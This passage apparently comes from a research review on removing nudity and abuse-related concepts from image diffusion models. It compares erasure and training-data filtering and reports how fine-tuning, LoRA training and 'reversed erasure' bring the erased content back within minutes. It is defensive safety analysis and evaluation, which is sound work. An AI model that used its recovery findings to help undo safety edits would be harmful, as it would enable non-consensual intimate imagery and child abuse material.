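Nudity also returns after retraining. *Erased but Recoverable* erased it from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained each edited model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. The table gives the share of test prompts that produced nudity. Co-Erasing trains on pictures as well as words, and ResAlign and SHACE are designed to resist later training.

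| Method | Right after erasure | After personalising the model | After training a LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Co-Erasing did as well as SHACE before the new training but much worse after it, so a test at release would have missed the difference. With attack prompts, Co-Erasing's nudity rate rose from 12% to 77%. But the test counts bare feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so some of the increase may come from harmless images.

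UCE's removal looks permanent in the celebrity test but fragile in this one. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that it lasts because UCE redirects the name itself within cross-attention, which works well for concepts tied closely to particular words. Nudity isn't tied to particular words the way a celebrity is tied to a name. In their tests, UCE also left 64.9% of violent, hateful and similar content in place, so there was less removed content for retraining to bring back.

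Removed concepts can also return in models whose weights are never published, if the company lets customers fine-tune them through a paid service. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) proposes keeping the safety edit in a separate LoRA adapter, which is removed during fine-tuning and reattached afterwards. This suits a company that controls both steps, but someone running an open-weight model could leave the adapter off.

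### Deliberate recovery

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to bring back ten kinds of object that ESD and UCE had erased. They retrained the model either by personalising it on pictures of the erased object or by running an erasure objective in reverse. An image classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of the original model's pictures.

| Method | After erasure | After reversed erasure | After personalisation |
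|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Both types of retraining took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card, but Liu and Zhang timed them only on the cassette player. The classifier recognised it in 6.75% of the original model's pictures, so there was little to restore.

The study concludes that the erased concepts were still in the model. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the study has no control model that never knew the objects. Personalisation supplies pictures of the object, so it can teach the model a concept as well as revive one. After UCE, it raised recognition of chainsaws from zero to 98.5%. That is well above the original model's 77.25%, so it looks more like teaching than revival. Personalisation also lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15%. The paper is unclear about whether the reversed erasure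 takes its training signal from the erased model or the original. If it's the original, the edited model may only have been copying that model. For someone deciding whether to publish a model, though, it makes little practical difference whether a user revived the concept or retaught it in seven minutes.

### Rehearsing the retraining

ResAlign, by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, simulates later training while it erases. It repeatedly makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly, checks how much harmful ability came back, and adjusts the original to reduce that. The objective to minimise is

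H(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

where θ is the model's weights and θ_FT the weights after the simulated training. H measures how well the model handles explicit pictures, and R measures how far its other abilities have changed. The bracket is the harm that retraining would bring back.

Suppose one edit gives H = −10, which rises to −4 after retraining, and another gives H = −8, which rises only to −7. Ordinary erasure would prefer the first because its initial H is lower. ResAlign also adds β times the rise in H. With β = 0.5, and leaving out R because it is equal for both, the first edit scores −10 + 3 = −7 and the second scores −8 + 0.5 = −7.5, so ResAlign prefers the second.

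To adjust the original weights θ, ResAlign must estimate how changing them would affect the fine-tuned weights θ_FT. Tracing this effect through every step of the simulated training would take far too much memory. ResAlign instead treats θ_FT as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to θ, so it can estimate the effect from the final weights alone.

On prompts likely to produce sexual images, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 36.0% of the time. ResAlign cut this to 0.1%, but the rate rose to 1.9% after further training on one harmless dataset and to 6.9% after training on another. With AdvUnlearn, the rate started at 1.8% and rose to 10.4% and 29.8% after training on the same two datasets.

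Most of the benefit came from varying the simulated training. On the first collection, nudity returned to 22.7% without any simulated training and to 18.3% with a single fixed simulation. Varying the pictures lowered that to 3.2%, and also varying the training settings lowered it to 1.9%. A model protected against one kind of retraining may therefore have little protection against another.

ResAlign also left the model able to learn new faces almost as well as the unedited one, and nudity was at 0.5% afterwards. That would be useful against NCII, because users could add a likeness without accidentally restoring explicit content. It wouldn't stop someone from adding explicit pictures to the training set. When Li and colleagues increased the share of such pictures, harmful output rose for every method, though ResAlign's stayed well below the others'. They think complete resistance may be impossible,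 because an attacker can treat the erased concept as something new to learn, and these models are good at learning from a few examples.

### Making the concept harder to relearn

Meta-unlearning, from Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, also simulates retraining, but on the erased concept itself. It tries to make that training slow and to make it damage the model. Let g_f be the gradient of the error on explicit pictures and g_r the gradient of the error on harmless ones. Besides erasing the concept, the method shrinks

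τ · ‖g_f‖² + τζ · (g_f · g_r)

where τ is the size of the simulated step and ζ is a weight. A small g_f means that each step of retraining teaches the model little about nudity. A negative g_f · g_r means that learning about nudity makes the model worse at related harmless things, such as skin. For example, if g_f = (1, 0) and g_r = (−0.5, 1), a retraining step of size 0.1 lowers the error on explicit pictures by about 0.1 and raises the error on harmless ones by about 0.05. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction.

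Researchers added the method to several existing erasures of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the models on harmless or explicit pictures. The unedited model produced nudity for 97.2% of the test prompts.

| Erasure | Right after erasure | After harmless training | After explicit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% |
| ESD-u with meta-unlearning | 0.0% | 4.2% | 26.1% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
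| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4% | 4.2% | 25.4% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.2% | 5.6% | 13.4% |

The method works well against accidental return of the removed concept but only modestly against deliberate recovery. With ESD-u, the protected model needed about twice as much training on explicit content to reach a similar level of nudity (23.9%, compared with 21.8% for the unprotected model). If recovery takes seven minutes, doubling that time won't deter many people.

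The self-destruction also seems to be temporary. When Gao and colleagues retrained a protected model on explicit pictures, the first image it generated of a woman had no human features. Within a dozen retraining steps, it was generating images of women again, though not very good ones.

Pan, Gao and colleagues, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, tried to exploit networks' tendency to lose old abilities as they learn new ones. When Li and colleagues tested two versions of this method, harmless training brought nudity back to 22–28%. The version that erased more also raised FID from 16.9 to 47.2, a severe loss of quality.

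### Leaving some parts of the model alone

*Erased but Recoverable* introduces SHACE, a method that erases concepts without simulating retraining. It first finds attention heads that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes, then keeps the erasure out of them. The reasoning is that later training tends to return these heads to their original behaviour, which would undo any part of the edit stored there.

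To find stable heads, the program fine-tunes the original model on harmless subjects and compares each head's outputs before and after. It summarises the outputs by their r main directions, and calculates

similarity = ‖U₀ᵀ U‖² / r

where the columns of U₀ and U are the directions before and after, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With a single direction that turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.8² = 0.64. The score also takes into account how much the size of the outputs changes. SHACE then freezes the 30 most stable heads in cross-attention and erases the concept with an objective based on ESD's.

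Freezing some heads clearly helps removal last, but the paper's own tests cast doubt on its explanation, because the choice of heads seems to matter much less. With guns as the erased concept and no heads frozen, personalising the model on a dog raised the share of prompts that produced a gun from 0% to 34%. Freezing the 30 most stable heads limited this to 6%, while freezing either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones limited it to 4%. The most stable heads did better against attack prompts, at 16% compared with 42% and 38% for the other two sets, but most of that gap was there before the dog training.

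### What the tests leave out

All these results depend on the kind of retraining the researchers tried and on when they stopped.

| Method | Later training tested | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| ResAlign | Harmless pictures, and mixtures with explicit ones | 500 steps |
| Meta-unlearning | Harmless pictures, and explicit ones | 300 steps |
| SHACE | Harmless pictures | 600 steps |

*Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that no existing erasure method, including SHACE, has a general guarantee against retraining on the erased concept. *GIFT* (2025) targets this kind of malicious retraining and includes tests on objects, styles and explicit content.

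A determined person could train for more than a few hundred steps and change approach after a failed attempt. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveyed 15 recent defences against malicious fine-tuning and found that their developers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks not adapted to the defence. The experiments above also use Stable Diffusion models, so they show little about video generators or diffusion transformers.

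The evidence that removed concepts resist accidental return is stronger, partly because it comes from developers of competing methods as well as from the inventors. *Erased but Recoverable* presents a competitor to ResAlign, but still found that ResAlign's nudity rate barely changed after harmless training. ResAlign did worse with guns, where attack prompts succeeded 36% of the time before personalisation and 56% after.

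### Restricting the release

A developer can also limit who gets the weights, or release only some of them. With staged access, the developer first runs the model on its own servers or gives it to selected testers, and publishes the weights later or not at all. This gives the developer time to find out how quickly people can retrain the model before deciding whether to publish, since it can't recall copies afterward.

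The time before release is useful only if someone runs the right tests. Stable Diffusion 1.0 went through a beta test before its release in August 2022, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the testers had tried to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with it. A test of an erasure would need to include people trying to restore the removed concept by retraining the model.

Publishing only some layers is a compromise between open weights and a hosted service. Users could run and adapt most of the model themselves, but they would need the developer's servers to run the missing layers for each picture. The developer could refuse requests or cut off a user. The developer would have to withhold layers of the denoiser, since anyone can replace a standard text encoder such as CLIP with a public copy. But a generator runs its denoiser about fifty times per picture, and data would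 have to travel back and forth at every step. Users would also lose the privacy and independence that attract many of them to open weights. The protection would last only until someone trained replacement layers, perhaps starting from those of a similar open model.

### Does added friction reduce harm?

Kamachee and colleagues think erasure is worthwhile even if determined people can undo it and older models without it are already available, because inconvenience deters some people. Their history of the field gives this some support. People could make fake explicit pictures long before 2022, but it took skill with image editors or unreliable early generators. Abuse grew rapidly once making the pictures became easier. The main US hotline for child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports also cover other kinds of exploitation,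 such as grooming guides, and awareness of AI was growing too, so the rise can't all be due to easier image generation.

Users also move to better models quickly, so safeguards on a new model can matter even when unprotected ones exist. Wan came out in early 2025, and by October it dominated the explicit videos that Kamachee and colleagues counted on a large sharing platform. In explicit forums, however, the older Stable Video Diffusion still accounted for 45.5% of the search results, compared with 40.1% for Wan.

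The strongest objection to erasure that resists retraining is that only one person has to undo it. If restoring nudity to a model takes 100 hours and 10,000 people download the result, the work comes to 36 seconds per person. Most people who make NCII with an app never train anything, so resistant erasure doesn't hinder them once a restored version is in circulation. It mainly delays that version and lowers its quality. Whether the public has any difficulty getting a restored version then depends on the platforms that host altered models, which can remove such versions or make them hard to find.

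Erasure that only makes a concept harder to restore could also backfire by making developers overconfident. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", the 2023 paper that introduced ESD, showed this overconfidence. A company that believes the erasure will last might publish a capable model it would otherwise have kept on its servers.

Erasure probably reduces harm when a developer is going to publish the weights anyway. Resistance to the accidental return of erased concepts is the easier part to justify, since it takes little extra computing (about an hour on one graphics card for ResAlign) and spares ordinary users from unknowingly restoring explicit content. The case for relying on erasure to make an otherwise unsafe release acceptable is much weaker, because the best-documented resistance to deliberate recovery only roughly doubles the work of someone trying to restore a concept.

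## Does leaving material out of training work better?

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a concept by finding the unwanted pictures in the training data and deleting them before training. For image models, there is no clear evidence that this filtering works better than erasure, and redoing it takes far more computing time. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, training the first Stable Diffusion took 200,000 hours on data-centre graphics cards. UCE, by comparison, edits a finished model in about a second. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training has to retrain the model or use erasure.

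### Keeping two kinds of picture apart

Deleting only the harmful pictures from the training data isn't enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. The greatest concern is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which a model might produce after learning from ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content.

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends that developers of open models make their "best efforts" to keep pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, wrote the guidelines with another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, and several AI companies. It expects a significant benefit but warns that cleaning the data too much could make a model worse at unrelated things.

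*All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten companies that joined the initiative with Thorn, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that several had filtered abuse material out of their data, but that more companies needed measures against combinations. By then, a working group at IEEE, a standards body, had voted to send a draft standard on child safety in AI to ballot.

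Developers still have to decide which of the two kinds of picture to remove. Stability AI faced this decision in 2022 and chose to remove pornography. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic ones, according to *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022).

Removing explicit pictures also helps protect adults from NCII, unlike removing pictures of children. A developer can't protect adults by keeping them separate from explicit content, because the explicit pictures already show adults. The only other option is to remove all pictures of people. Researchers trained an image model called GLIDE this way and couldn't get it to draw people, but few users would want such a model.

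### Finding the pictures to remove

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested removing pictures of children from the training data, the option that Stability AI had turned down. They chose it partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They first compared more than 20 automatic detectors on 10,000 captioned pictures of people. The table shows the best detector of each kind.

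| What the detector uses | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The best detector misses 6.1% of pictures of children, which matters at the scale of commercial training data. If 7% of the 2.32 billion pictures in Stable Diffusion's original dataset showed a child, the detector would miss about 10 million of them (2.32 billion × 0.07 × 0.061).

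The combined detector also removes many pictures that don't show children. The researchers ran it on two training sets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures, and it removed about 27% of each. They estimate that only about 7% of the pictures in the smaller set showed a child, so roughly three quarters of the pictures removed from that set didn't. Filtering the larger set took eight data-centre graphics cards nine days.

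### What filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion's denoiser from scratch on each set, with and without the filter. Testing for abuse material would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Like abuse material, this combines something the filter should have removed with something still in the data. Human raters judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

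Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. Someone using a filtered model needed at most 12 tries for a 95% chance of success, which implies that a little over one try in five worked. The filtered model trained on the larger set needed at most nine, perhaps because the filter had left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in that set, compared with about 9,800 in the smaller one. Filtering also made the children in the generated pictures look older. Raters put their average age at about 15, compared with under eight for the unfiltered models.

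Brief fine-tuning removed most of the protection that filtering gave. One filtered model then needed one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed the same number as its counterpart, although the children still looked about three years older. Filtering made no significant difference to models that the researchers had personalised.

To test whether a perfect filter would hold up better, the researchers used Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. The model can't have learned the character, and none of their prompts produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. The name could have helped, since it contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, but a scrambled name worked almost as well (85 of 100) once they had also trained the text encoder.

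This result also provides the kind of control missing from Liu and Zhang's experiments on bringing back erased objects, and it confirms that a model can quickly learn something it never knew.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to models on a company's servers and none to open-weight models. "None" seems slightly too strong, because someone still has to do the fine-tuning. Glasses, the stand-in, may also be easier to produce than the real target, since they change only a small part of a picture. But commercial datasets are far larger than these two, so a filter that misses the same share of pictures would leave many more behind.

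### Harm to related concepts

Filtering, like erasure, can damage harmless concepts that often appear alongside the target. Filtering the larger set made the model trained on it draw playgrounds less reliably. Every picture in that set contained a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playground pictures. The smaller set had many pictures without people, and filtering it the same way did not measurably harm the model's playgrounds.

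Both filtered models produced older women when prompted for "mother". On the larger set, prompts for "mother" and "woman" also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others, including worse pictures of playgrounds on the smaller set. As with erasure, the damage mostly didn't show up in a general measure of picture quality, which changed significantly in only two cases.

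Stability AI had a similar problem when it filtered unsafe pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. A classifier estimated the probability that each picture was unsafe, and the company discarded those that scored above 0.1. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), this drastically reduced the number of people in the data, and users found it harder to generate pictures of people. Within weeks the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser threshold of 0.98.

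### Stable Diffusion 2 compared with erased models

Several erasure papers use Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an example of a model trained on filtered data. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) counted NudeNet detections on I2P prompts.

| Model | *Semantic Surgery* | *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 751 | 376 |
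| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered data) | 515 | 197 |
| 1.4 after MACE | 123 | – |
| 1.4 after ESD-u | 55 | – |
| 1.4 after the paper's own erasure | – | 22 |

Version 2.1 had 31% fewer detections than version 1.4 in one test and 48% fewer in the other, while the erasures cut them by 84% to 94%. Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, call the effect of the filtered data "only a minor improvement".

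This comparison favors erasure because version 2.1 had the looser filter and erasure does best on ordinary prompts. But Gandikota and colleagues found that even version 2.0, which had the strict filter, could generate nudity.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) offers better evidence about filtering itself than the two versions of Stable Diffusion, which also differ in other ways, such as their text encoders. Researchers trained the same image model several times, varying the share of unsafe pictures in its data from 0% to 9.6%. The model produced more unsafe pictures when it learned from more of them, and removing them from the data did little harm to quality. Yet even with none in the data, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe, by a definition that includes violence and hate as well as sexual content. Stricter labelling didn't eliminate these outputs, and later training reduced the benefit of filtering.

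### What people did with the two versions

Kamachee and colleagues regard Stable Diffusion 2 as a success for filtering. They searched a large model-sharing platform for model variants that specialise in explicit content and found 37,075 based on version 1 but only 186 based on version 2.

Much of this gap may reflect popularity. Dividing the number of explicit variants by the reported ratio of explicit to ordinary variants gives a rough count of the ordinary ones.

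| | Explicit variants | Explicit variants per ordinary one | Ordinary variants (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Version 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |

Version 1 also had about 81 times as many ordinary variants as version 2. If people had made explicit variants of version 2 at the same rate as for version 1, there would have been about 455 of them instead of 186. That is a 59% reduction, which is worthwhile but much smaller than the 199-fold difference in raw counts.

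The filter may also have caused some of the unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote forum users who said that people abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate explicit content. But users also complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles, which Stability AI attributed to the new text encoder rather than the filter. The counts don't show how much each cause contributed. The ratio could also understate the filter's effect, because people have more reason to build an explicit variant of a model that draws nudity badly.

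Alibaba reported scoring all of Wan 2.1's training data for explicit content and filtering out what was inappropriate, yet Wan became the leading open-weight model for explicit video. Alibaba gave no details about the filtering, so it's unclear whether the filter missed too much or fine-tuning restored the model's ability to generate explicit content.

The two main studies are compatible because Creţu and colleagues measured what someone could do with a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues measured what people chose to do. Needing twelve tries or a short training run won't stop a determined person, but most people use whatever works with the least effort. In late 2022 that was version 1, which anyone could still download. The low count for version 2 therefore doesn't show how much abuse the filter prevented, because people who wanted explicit pictures may have kept using version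 1.

### Does filtering resist retraining better?

The strongest evidence that filtering resists retraining better than later removal comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining and were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. In the largest models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as much retraining text after filtering out whole documents as after using an unlearning method, and 13 times as much after filtering out individual words or parts of words. The advantage grew with model size.

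Image models may benefit less from filtering than language models do. Technical knowledge takes a lot of text to teach, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting good text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. But explicit pictures are easy to find, and an image model can learn a new face or character from a handful of examples. No published study appears to have trained one copy of an image model on data with a concept filtered out, erased the same concept from another copy, and compared how much retraining each could withstand.

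### Using filtering and erasure together

Filtering and erasure could compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Filtering reduces what the model learns, so there should be less residual knowledge for an unusual prompt to reach. Erasure could then suppress what the model learned from pictures the filter missed. It could also be applied to the text encoder, which developers often take ready-made. Creţu and colleagues used a ready-made encoder, so their filter was never applied to the data from which the encoder had learned what "child" means.

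Kamachee and colleagues recommend filtering the training data and using erasure as a second line of defence. However, filtering might make some erasure methods less effective. ESD, for example, relies on the model's response to a concept's name, and filtering may weaken that response while leaving the model able to produce the concept in other ways.

The closest test so far of filtering followed by erasure is on language models. *DETER* (2026) filtered a model's training documents and then used the highest-scoring rejected ones as examples of what not to learn, interleaving this suppression with ordinary training instead of doing it afterwards. The unwanted knowledge was then substantially harder to teach the model than after filtering alone or unlearning after training, and the model's other abilities suffered only slightly.

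Combining filtering with erasure seems to be untested for image and video models. Creţu and colleagues list it as a question for future research. A fair test would need to compare four versions of one model: unedited, filtered, erased, and both filtered and erased. It would need to measure how each version responds to ordinary prompts, probes and retraining, and how much damage related concepts suffer.

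Combining filtering with erasure could help a lot if their effects multiply. Suppose a filtered model produces an unwanted picture in 22% of tries, and erasure then removes nine tenths of those. The rate falls to 2.2%, and the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of getting such a picture rises from 13 to 135. That would mainly help a company that runs the model on its own servers.
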